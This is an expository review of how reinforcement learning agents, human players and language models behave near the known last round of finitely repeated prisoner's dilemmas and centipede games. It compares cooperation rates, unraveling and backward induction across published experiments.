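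Weis and colleagues intended their 100-round episodes to approximate an endless game, so they didn't set out to test a known horizon. Defecting in the last round of their game gains an agent 1 point whatever its partner does. The agent has no reason to give up that point. Its fixed-policy partners never learn, and its objective doesn't include how its defection will affect other learners in later episodes. If the agents could learn to recognise round 100, training would push them to defect there.

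Predictive policy improvement would learn to defect in the last round very slowly. With the settings Weis and colleagues report, an estimated gain of 1 point raises the odds of defecting by only about 1% with each network update. Over all 30 updates, the odds would rise by at most about 35%. An agent that cooperated in the last round 95% of the time would still do so about 93% of the time. The agents can learn much faster whether to cooperate in earlier rounds, because those choices can affect many later payoffs. So even if these agents cooperated in round 100, we would learn little about whether they would keep doing so with more training. A2C has no such limit and would be a better test.

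Uncertainty about the partner might still delay unraveling, as it does in the model by Kreps and colleagues, but it gives little support to cooperation in the last two rounds. The random policies could serve as the possible tit-for-tat player in that model. However, a random policy has only about a one in 200 chance of cooperating in all of the first 98 rounds with a partner that always cooperates, so an agent that has seen unbroken cooperation until then is almost certainly facing another learner. Telling the agents who their partner is would remove this uncertainty.

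### What happens near the end

None of these papers reports how often two trained, cooperating agents still cooperate in the final rounds. Foerster et al. and Aghajohari et al. show how likely an agent is to cooperate after each outcome of the previous round. Meulemans et al. follow play over a sequence of episodes with naive partners, but for pairs of learning-aware agents they report average rewards. Weis et al. plot play within an episode but discuss only how the agents identify and influence each other, not what they do as round 100 approaches.

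Late defection would barely show in average rewards. In the game that Weis and colleagues use, mutual cooperation earns 1 point per round and mutual defection earns nothing. Two agents that cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last would average 0.99, which is hard to tell from full cooperation on a graph. If they defected in the last five rounds, they would still average 0.95.

A clearer test would give the agents the round number, record their cooperation rate in every round throughout training, and distinguish the last round of an episode from the last round of the whole sequence of episodes. The table shows the behaviour that the ten-round game's payoffs would favour if the agents played a known number of episodes and had learned to cooperate in earlier rounds.

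| Pair | Round 10 of an early episode | Round 10 of the last episode |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | Both learn to defect | Both defect |
| Learning-aware agent and naive learner | The learning-aware agent sometimes cooperates to reward cooperation in round 9; its partner learns to defect | Both defect |
| Two learning-aware agents that remember earlier episodes | Both may cooperate, because each can retaliate in the next episode | Both defect |

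Comparing the two columns would help show why agents cooperate in round ten. If they do so to influence their partner in later episodes, they should stop in the last episode. If they have not learned that defection earns more, they should cooperate about as often in the last episode as in earlier ones. A researcher could also change the number of episodes and check whether the drop in cooperation still comes at the end.

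The original problem returns if the agents know when the whole sequence of episodes will end. Twenty episodes of ten rounds form a game of 200 rounds, and two agents that remember every round and care only about their total payoff have no reason to cooperate in the last round. The Nash proof then applies to all 200 rounds, so cooperation throughout the earlier episodes is not an equilibrium either. Cooperation can still last in practice if the agents learn too slowly to find the profitable defections, or if they still expect some of their partners to be naive learners they can influence.

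Meulemans and colleagues observed that learning-aware agents first led naive partners to cooperate and then exploited them towards the end of the sequence. Agents would be expected to do this if they can detect that the sequence is about to end, since they will soon have no use for their partner's cooperation. But an extorter also has to teach its partner to cooperate before exploiting it, so there would be some delay even without a known end. Longer sequences would separate the two explanations, because the time needed to teach a partner shouldn't depend on how many episodes remain.

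LOLA avoids this problem because its formula always accounts for one more update by the partner, even when training is about to stop. Its agents therefore never treat an episode as the last and stop trying to influence each other. For agents that optimise over a whole sequence of episodes, a researcher could end the sequence at random, with no known maximum length. Each episode could still end at a known tenth round, but the agents would never know which episode was their last together.

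## Do people learn to defect earlier?

People who play a repeated dilemma many times can learn from one game to the next, much as an agent learns between episodes. In most of the experiments below, players know the number of rounds, earn money for their points and change partners after every game. Because they change partners, they are more like agents trained in a population than a fixed pair trained together. The results of two well-known experiments seemed to conflict on whether players learn to defect earlier.

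### Opposite answers from similar games

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year students play 25 games of ten rounds each. The students first had to learn to cooperate. In the first five games, only 18% of pairs cooperated for at least four rounds and then both defected to the end once either player had defected. In the last five games, 96% did.

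Once they had learned this pattern, the students planned to defect earlier and earlier. The average round in which they planned to start defecting fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25. In 198 of 621 cases, the student's partner defected first, so Selten and Stoecker could not observe the student's own plan and inferred it from the reasons and expectations that students reported during play. They doubted whether the trend would continue until cooperation disappeared.

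One explanation for the shift toward earlier defection is a simple learning rule. If Ann's partner defects before she planned to, she may plan to defect one round earlier in the next game. She may also do this if both defect in the same round, but it is less likely. If she defects first, she can't tell how much longer her partner would have cooperated, so she may wait one round longer next time. Defection keeps moving earlier only if the first two adjustments outweigh the third.

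Andreoni and Miller also used ten-round games, but found that first defections came later as players gained experience. Among 14 people who played 20 games, the average first defection moved from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel suggest in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that differences in the payoffs or in how each team measured defection could explain the conflict. The payoffs are an unlikely explanation because they were almost the same on a common scale. If the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection counts as 1, defecting on a cooperator gained 1.7 in both experiments, and cooperating with a defector lost 1.2 in the first and 1.3 in the second.

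The measures differed much more. Selten and Stoecker looked only at games in which cooperation had taken hold, while Andreoni and Miller averaged over all games. Suppose half of all players initially defect in round 1 out of confusion and the other half wait until round 10. The average first defection is in round 5.5. If everyone later learns to defect in round 8, the average rises to 8, even though the players who had cooperated longest now defect two rounds sooner.

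### How payoffs and game length affect cooperation

Embrey and colleagues found both changes when they reanalysed data from five earlier experiments, with 340 participants in all. People increasingly used threshold strategies, and in Andreoni and Miller's data the share of play that fitted one rose from 29% in the first game to 79% in the last. Early defections became rarer as a result, while cooperation in the last round soon fell.

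Embrey and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 212 students, who played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation earned each player 51 points per round, and mutual defection earned 39. In an easy version, a player who defected on a cooperator earned 63 and left the partner with 22. In a hard version, the defector earned 87 and the cooperator 5.

To measure how attractive cooperation was, they imagined a player who considers only two strategies: always defecting, or cooperating until someone defects. In the ten-round example, these are S_0 and S_10. If Ann's partner plays S_10, Ann earns 30 with S_10 and 14 with S_0. If her partner plays S_0, she earns 9 with S_10 and 10 with S_0. Cooperating is therefore better if she thinks the chance of meeting an S_10 player is above 1 in 17, or about 6%. The table gives this minimum belief for each version of the experiment.

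| Version | Minimum belief | Round-one cooperation, games 1–15 | Round-one cooperation, games 16–30 | Average first defection, games 1–15 | Average first defection, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 5.3 | 5.3 |

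Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperating would require the same belief about the other player in the easy four-round game and the hard eight-round game. If people cooperate in long games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game, but round-one cooperation didn't differ significantly between the two. This suggests that people cooperate more in longer games mainly because cooperation is worth more in them. However, the gap in later games was 12 percentage points, and each version had only three sessions, so length may also have had some separate effect.

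In the easy eight-round game, the average first defection stayed at round 5.3 because two changes offset each other. Fewer pairs had a defection in round one, but among pairs that cooperated in round one, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier every ten games. Cooperation declined first in the last round. In the two rounds before it, cooperation rose and then fell, and the decline began in the later of the two. After 30 games, cooperation in round one had not begun to fall.

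### A model of how people revise their strategies

Thirty games were too few to show where this process would end, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player's choices. A player in this model, unlike a policy-gradient agent, chooses a whole strategy before each game. The player can choose any threshold strategy, tit-for-tat, or a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting.

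Ann starts with a weight for each strategy, based on how common she thinks it is. After each game, she multiplies all the weights by a number θ, usually below 1, so that older games count for less. She then adds 1 to the weight of the strategy that best fits her partner's moves. If several threshold strategies fit equally well, she divides the 1 among them. In the easy eight-round game, the average θ was 0.83. At that value, a game has about 16% as much influence as one played ten games later.

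Ann next works out what each strategy would earn against the partners she expects. She then chooses as a Boltzmann learner does, picking strategy k with probability

p_k = exp(u_k/λ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/λ)

where u_k is the expected payoff of strategy k, the sum runs over all the strategies, and λ is the temperature. During the game, she may also make the opposite move from the one her strategy requires. The model lets these slips become rarer with experience.

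For example, suppose in the ten-round game Ann puts a weight of 3 on S_10 and 1 on S_9. Against that mix, S_9 would earn her 31 points on average and S_8 30. She then plays S_9 and meets a partner who defects in round nine, as S_8 does. If her θ is 0.8, her new weights are 2.4 on S_10, 0.8 on S_9 and 1 on S_8, and S_9's advantage over S_8 falls to about half a point. After three such partners in a row, S_8 becomes slightly better. Ann learns to defect earlier without working backwards from the last round or asking what her partners are learning.

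An experiment by Kagel and McGee, which Embrey and colleagues describe in their appendix, supports this picture. Teams of two discussed their choices before each move. They tried to defect one round before they expected their opponents to, without considering that their opponents might do the same.

Embrey and colleagues simulated 1,000 games with players whose learning parameters came from the real participants. In three of the four versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%. In the easy eight-round game, more than 80% of simulated players could still cooperate in round one after long experience, although cooperation was slowly declining.

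They then gave the simulated players from the easy eight-round game the payoffs of the hard one. Cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games, so the payoffs explain most of the difference in speed, rather than how the two groups learned. In the easy game, many strategies earned nearly the same. By the last game of the experiment, defecting first in round five or six earned the most, but players who waited longer lost little, so they had little reason to change.

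These simulations extrapolate from 30 games to 1,000 on the assumption that people keep learning in the same way. Embrey and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation might eventually settle above zero.

### Four hundred games with the same people

Mao, Dworkin and colleagues observed real players for much longer in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). They recruited 113 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play 20 ten-round games on each of 20 weekdays. The 94 who completed the experiment played an average of 375 games. In each round, each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator earned 1.

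For about a week, the first defection moved earlier, as in the shorter experiments. From day seven on, Mao and colleagues found no significant change from one day to the next. In 15 to 20% of games, nobody defected.

They traced this to 36 people, or 38% of those who finished. From day seven on, these players followed S_10 in at least 80% of their games. They earned less than the others on every day after the first. In a survey at the end, 38 people, including 33 of the 36, said they had deliberately kept cooperating in this way.

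Given the payoffs, such people can stop cooperation from unraveling completely. Suppose that a share a of the population always plays S_10 and everyone else plays S_0. An S_0 player earns 34 points against a persistent cooperator and 30 against another S_0 player. Switching to S_9 would change these scores to 52 and 28. The switch gains 18 points in a share a of games and loses 2 in the rest, so it is worthwhile once a is above 10%. With the payoffs of the ten-round example, just over 5% is enough.

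Mao and colleagues found nearly the same threshold in simulations of players who learn what strategies their partners use. When fewer than about 10% of players were persistent cooperators, the others ended up defecting from round one. With 40%, most of the others first defected in round eight, nine or ten, and this remained stable for 4,000 games.

But the simulated cooperators never change their strategy, so the simulation can't show that real cooperators would keep cooperating for 4,000 games. In Embrey and colleagues' simulations, every player except a few habitual defectors kept learning. Leaving out the most cooperative players made cooperation unravel only a little faster.

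The experiment's design may also have slowed unraveling. Cooperation rose overnight by about 17 percentage points in round nine and 14 in round ten, partly undoing the previous day's decline. Each person played in a group of fewer than 60, so they could expect to meet the same people several times, though without recognising them. Some players said the experiment's length made cooperation worthwhile for selfish reasons. Others mentioned fairness, guilt or their partner's earnings.

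Andreoni and Miller had earlier used the term "homemade altruism" for the tendency to cooperate that people bring to an experiment. In their test of the model by Kreps and colleagues, cooperation was highest in a group whose members had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat. The model predicts that players will cooperate at first and defect near the end even in their first game, but Selten and Stoecker's students had to learn this pattern.

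### Comparing people with trained agents

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with pairs of Q-learners in the same games. These games had no known last round. For the human players, the game continued after each round with a fixed probability of between 0.5 and 0.95, and the algorithms discounted future payoffs by the same factor. With the standard learning settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 versions of the game, and significantly more in eight. When the algorithms explored more, they cooperated more than people if both the reward for cooperation and the chance of another round were very high.

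People and algorithms also used different strategies. People mostly played tit-for-tat or cooperated until the first defection. Pairs of algorithms sometimes learned tit-for-tat, but almost never the second strategy. The second strategy became common when algorithms trained in larger groups with changing partners, which is how people play in these experiments. Some of the difference between people and trained agents may therefore come from how researchers match them. The comparison doesn't show which would defect earlier before a known end.

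The human experiments are more informative about how payoffs affect unraveling. People and agents that want more points have the same incentive to defect one round sooner, and both may take a long time to move to the best strategy if several earn almost the same. People were also slower to learn both to cooperate early and to defect late when Bereby-Meyer and Roth made the payoffs in a ten-round game random without changing their averages. Noise in sampled returns could slow an agent in the same way.

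The number of games is a poor basis for comparing people with learned agents. Mao and colleagues' players played at most 400 games, while Friedrich and colleagues trained their DQN sellers for 50,000 episodes. People read the rules before they start and can change their whole plan after one betrayal. In the easy eight-round game, 57% of people cooperated in the very first round, whereas naive learners usually start with no tendency to reciprocate. Human play settled after about 120 games, but we can't infer from that how many episodes an agent would need.

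Human social preferences are a bigger obstacle. The persistent cooperators accepted lower earnings for weeks. An agent trained only on its own payoff would learn not to do this if it knew which round was last and had enough training, so the levelling-off that Mao and colleagues observed is no reason to expect the same in a pair of naive learners. A researcher could test the mechanism by training agents in a population where a fixed share of partners always plays S_10. In the ten-round game, if that share is above about 5%, constant defection by all the learning agents is no longer an equilibrium, although they might still fail to discover that S_9 earns more.

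## What do language models do as the last round approaches?

A language model usually reads the number of rounds in its prompt, the text that a researcher's program sends it, so it doesn't have to play the game thousands of times to learn how long it lasts. In each round the program sends a new prompt with the payoffs, the total number of rounds, the current round and the moves so far, and the model replies with its choice. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

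The model therefore has one fixed policy, and its ten moves are that policy's outputs for ten different prompts. If it cooperates for nine rounds and then defects, it has responded to a change in the prompt, whereas unraveling is a change in the policy itself. If a model plays a thousand ten-round games and no prompt mentions an earlier game, it will defect no sooner in the last game than in the first, except by chance. If a researcher included records of earlier games in the prompt, the model might start to defect earlier, as people do, but its weights would stay the same.

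A model may also change its behavior during a game for reasons unrelated to the last round. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello in which Llama 2 played 100 rounds against an opponent that always defected. When the model could see the whole history, it began to cooperate unconditionally after round 50.

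### Twenty-five models in ten-round games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers. The prompt told them they would play ten rounds with the same player and gave the number of the current round. The ten games included the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, three variants of it, and several games in which players share a cost or a resource. Nine of the most capable models played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, once for each combination of game and program. The other 16 also played against each other and themselves, five times for each combination.

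The table shows how often seven of the models cooperated, averaged over all their games and opponents.

| Model | Games | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 79.2% | 62.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 75.6% | 64.4% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 73.6% | 65.5% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0% |
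| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 41.1% | 32.1% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 57.4% | 50.0% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of its 72 games in round nine and in 41 in round ten, so its overall rate barely changed in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round nine and in none in round ten. GPT-5 Nano defected almost all the time.

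The per-model game counts in Affonso's tables add up to exactly the 7,668 games he reports for all 25 models, and they fit the percentages, so a note in his supplement that gives only 7 to 20 games per model appears to be wrong. His software excluded unreadable replies, which made up less than 1% of the total, so the results avoid the error that counted Kimi K2's empty replies as defections.

### Does cooperating in the last round show a preference?

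Affonso calls models like Opus 4.6 terminal cooperators, meaning that they seem to value cooperation for its own sake. He describes Gemini 3 Pro as a strategic exploiter and GPT-5 Nano as an unconditional defector. Several models fit none of these labels. A model counts as a strategic exploiter only if it cooperates in more than half of its games in round nine and in fewer than a tenth in round ten. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also drop almost to zero in round ten, but they cooperate too rarely in round nine to qualify. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't meet any of the three definitions either.

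The labels also suggest motives, which the cooperation rates alone can't establish. Opus 4.6's 57% combines games against very different opponents, and its rate in any round depends heavily on what those opponents have just done. Over the whole game, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated in the previous round and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected.

The published tables don't show whether Opus's 57% cooperation rate in the final round was a response to the approaching end. If 59% of its opponents cooperated in round nine, Opus's usual reciprocity would produce that rate without any such response. But if 72% of them cooperated, which was their average over the first nine rounds, Opus must have defected in round ten against nearly a quarter of the opponents that had just cooperated.

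The figure also combines different games. In the harsh version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator earns 7 points, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get by both cooperating. A model that tried to take turns would count as defecting half the time. In another game, players decide whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only if it isn't too crowded. The best choice depends on what the others do, so backward induction doesn't predict a cooperation rate of zero.

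Affonso compares the Claude models with people and reports that people cooperate in only 10 to 20% of final rounds. But people in these experiments play each other, and they often have a reason to retaliate because their partner defected before the end. Opus 4.6 played only against programs that ignore how many rounds are left.

If Opus did cooperate in round ten with every partner that had just cooperated, it may have done so because it cares about treating the partner fairly, because it was following tit-for-tat out of habit, or because it hadn't worked out that nothing comes after round ten. Its written explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Affonso sees this as consistent with a preference for cooperation, but acknowledges that the models may not be inclined to reason backwards. A model's explanation may also leave out what determined its choice.

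Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour is easier to interpret because it defected in round ten of every game, whatever its opponent had done. Affonso likens this to the reputation equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues. A simpler explanation is that the model cooperates while its partner can still retaliate and defects once retaliation is impossible. That strategy is S_9, the best response to tit-for-tat.

If Gemini 3 Pro were reasoning backwards from the last round, it would also cooperate less in round nine. But it cooperated in as many games in round nine as in round eight, and GPT-4.1 cooperated in only slightly fewer. These models recognise the last round but show no sign of expecting it to affect the round before. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because they were playing against programs that don't defect just because the end is near. A better test would be to tell the model that its opponent also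 knows the number of rounds and is trying to score as many points as possible.

GPT-5 Nano might have reasoned backward from the last round to the first, or it might treat each round as a separate game. Either would lead it to defect in every round. Testing it without a known last round would help distinguish these explanations, because the change would give it a new reason to cooperate only if it had been reasoning backward.

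### The same game with and without a known end

Pal and colleagues made this kind of comparison with five other models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. They used the payoffs of the ten-round example. The prompt gave the length of the interaction as 10 rounds in one version and at least 10 rounds in the other. Each model played one game against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 15 games per version.

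When the prompt gave only a minimum game length ("at least"), every model cooperated in all ten rounds. When it gave the exact length, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all five of its games, while the other four models cooperated to the end. When GPT-5 played itself, either copy could have gained 2 points by also defecting in round nine, but neither did.

The two versions differed only in how they described the game's length, which is good evidence that GPT-5 defected because round ten was known to be the last. The experiment also avoids the problem of mixed opponents, because every game reached round ten after nine rounds of mutual cooperation.

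The games provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Since both players had always cooperated, a model saw the same prompt in round ten whoever its opponent was. Pal and colleagues also chose settings that make the models' answers nearly deterministic. A model then usually gives its most probable answer, so it could cooperate every time whether it assigns cooperation a probability of 55% or 99%.

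Pal and colleagues also required the models to reply with a single letter and no explanation, though they set GPT-5 to reason at length before replying. In Affonso's experiment, the models could write out their thinking, and GPT-4.1 defected in all but one of its final rounds. Some of the models that cooperated to the end in Pal and colleagues' experiment might therefore have defected if they had been able to write more.

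### Why the other models kept cooperating

To defect in round ten, a model only has to recognise that the round is the last and that 5 points are more than 3. As Pal and colleagues point out, this doesn't require backward induction.

Pal and colleagues tested whether the models could make this choice at all by giving each model the same payoffs in a one-round game, 50 times, and stating that there would be no further interaction. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro defected 42 times, and Llama 3.3 never defected.

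Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o chose the selfish action when the prompt spelled out that nothing would follow, which counts against a general preference for cooperation. But they didn't choose it in round ten of a ten-round game. They may not have connected the statement that the game lasts ten rounds with the statement that this was round ten. Or they may treat a partner who has cooperated nine times differently from a stranger. A researcher could test these explanations by adding to the round-ten prompt that there will be no further interaction. If the model then defected, it had probably overlooked that the game was ending. If it still cooperated, loyalty to the partner or a tendency to continue the pattern would be more likely.

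Llama 3.3 cooperated even in the one-round game, which has no later rounds, so a failure to reason backwards can't explain its behaviour. It may prefer mutual cooperation or have misjudged the payoffs.

Other results suggest that the length of a game has little effect on Claude Sonnet 4's choices. Pal and colleagues varied the chance that the game would end after each round from 1% to 50%. They told the models this chance and asked what they would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. Claude gave the same answers at every probability. GPT-5 was less likely to return to cooperation after mutual defection when the game was likely to end soon.

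Adding one sentence to the prompt that told the model to maximise its own points had a much larger effect. In a game lasting "several rounds", Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation, but it never cooperated once the sentence was added. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o also stopped cooperating in the first round, while GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 always cooperated in that round.

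Unlike a reinforcement learning agent, a language model therefore doesn't necessarily try to maximise the payoffs it is given in a prompt. It has to interpret what it is supposed to do, and cooperation in round ten may reflect that interpretation. But the added sentence didn't make Claude a better player, because always defecting earns little against a partner that reciprocates.

In some experiments, researchers tell the models the number of rounds but use methods that can't detect a defection confined to the last one. According to Pal and colleagues, Huynh and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and GPT-4o that they would play exactly ten rounds. Huynh and colleagues then used classifiers to match each model's play to one of four strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat, or repeating a move that worked well and switching otherwise. None of these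 strategies depends on the round number, so the classifiers would most likely label a model that played S_9 as an ordinary cooperator.

### Older models

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older GPT models. The prompts included the total number of rounds, which was ten, and the current round number. Each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 10 and the other earned nothing.

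GPT-4 cooperated until its opponent defected, then defected for the rest of the game, even if the opponent went back to cooperating. It earned 80 points both against a program that always cooperated and against itself, so it cooperated in all ten rounds, since defecting in the last one would have earned it 82. Akata and colleagues report that in further tests, GPT-4's behavior also didn't change in the last round or when they varied the probability that the game would continue.

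They suggest that GPT-4 may be unable to reason backwards because developers train language models to predict the next token. That explanation now looks too broad, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also learned to predict the next token, and both defect when they reach a known last round. GPT-4 could also exploit a partner if the prompt made the opportunity clear. When Akata and colleagues told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round.

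Llama 2 and one of the older GPT models cooperated in every round with every opponent, including a program that always defected, against which they earned nothing. Their cooperation in round ten was clearly not a response to the game ending, because they didn't respond to anything else in the game either. A final-round cooperation rate of 100% can thus come from a model that cooperates regardless of what happens in the game, so a researcher needs to check how the model responds to defection before looking for a motive.

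How a model reacts to an uncertain end can also depend on the wording of the prompt or the version of the model. Pal and colleagues note that GPT-4 defected in every round of Akata's experiment when the prompt gave a probability of the game ending, even a very small one. In their own tests, GPT-4o and the other newer models usually kept cooperating.

### The last move of a centipede game

In a centipede game, the player who moves last doesn't need to predict anyone else's choice. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of a six-turn game with a shared pot that starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn. Taking ends the game and gives that player 75% of the pot and the other player 25%. If the last player passes, both get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other.

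Passing on the last turn of the equal-split version is similar to cooperating in round ten, because the player gives up some of its own payoff to benefit the other and no later move remains in which the other could reciprocate. In the zero-payoff version, passing on the last turn hurts both players, so even a generous player should take.

Saponara and colleagues described each turn in the prompt and recorded the probability the model assigned to taking. The models played no games and answered without reasoning first. The prompts gave the full rules, so the models could know how the game would end. The eight models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and its smaller Mini and Nano versions, two sizes of Qwen3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B.

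GPT-5.1 passed on every turn of the equal-split game, including the last. In the zero-payoff game, its probability of taking rose sharply in the second half, so it did respond to how the game ended. It also did well on a test of the rules. An inability to reason backwards can't explain why it gave up money on the last turn, so that choice is better evidence of a preference for fair outcomes than Opus 4.6's 57%. But the last turn comes after five passes, so GPT-5.1 might have been returning the other player's earlier generosity.

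Llama 3.3 was also less likely to choose "take" on the last turn of the equal-split game, which fits its cooperation in Pal's one-round dilemma. But its probability of taking also fell on the fourth turn of both versions, which a preference for equal splits at the end doesn't explain.

GPT-5.4 Nano, the smaller Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 chose "take" on most turns, close to what backward induction predicts. But the first two had an overall chance of success below 23% on the comprehension test, and GPT-5.4 Nano almost always failed its fourth question. These two may have made choices that look rational without understanding the game, so behaviour that matches the prediction needs as much checking as behaviour that doesn't.

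Saponara and colleagues then told the models to act like someone who gave a certain weight to another person's payoff. The more weight the prompt assigned, the less likely the models generally were to take, except on the last turn of the zero-payoff game, where taking is better for both players. When the researchers measured the models' own preferences with a standard questionnaire, the answers changed with the prompt and the order of the options, which makes those preferences hard to describe as terminal values.

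### What training on the game would change

These models' final-round behaviour comes from training, but mostly from training for purposes other than playing repeated games. Affonso attributes the differences between developers to the methods they use to make models helpful and safe, though he acknowledges that his data can't establish the cause. Successive versions from one developer can also differ greatly. Claude Sonnet's final-round cooperation rate rose from 32% in version 4.5 to 59% in version 4.6. In the centipede game, GPT-5.1 usually passed, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took from the third turn on. Neither change is evidence of unraveling, because new versions differ in many ways and developers don't train them just to earn points in one repeated game.

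Unraveling becomes possible if researchers fine-tune a model on such a game, updating its weights according to the payoffs it earns. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would start from mutual cooperation, so they could skip the stage at which untrained networks usually learn to defect, and researchers could directly test whether cooperation lasts.

When the prompt gives the exact number of rounds, training would push each copy to defect in round ten, but only slowly if the copy almost never defected then at first. Measuring its initial probability of defecting, as Saponara and colleagues did for the centipede game, would help distinguish stable cooperation from slow learning.

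Two copies of a model that already plays S_9, as GPT-5 did, would start with an incentive to defect in round nine. A model that reasons in words might also extend defection to earlier rounds faster than an ordinary policy network. If training rewarded it for pointing out that defection in the last round can't be punished, it might apply the same argument to earlier rounds before it had experienced any gain from defecting there.

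Models can also be trained on rewards other than their own payoff. Pal and colleagues describe work by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), who fine-tuned a small language model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on moral principles. Some rewards depended on following a moral rule (deontological), and others on the overall outcome (utilitarian). Tennant and colleagues considered this a promising way to align models with human values. Their study was about moral behaviour rather than how models play near a known last round.

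A utilitarian reward would remove the temptation to defect in round ten if it were simply the two players' combined payoff. With a cooperating partner, cooperation would be worth 6 points and defection 5. With a defecting partner, cooperation would be worth 5 and defection 2. Cooperation would therefore be the better choice in every round, even if the model knew exactly when the game ended. A model trained on this reward would maximise it by cooperating in round ten, whereas a model trained on its own payoff would give up 2 points by cooperating with a cooperating partner.
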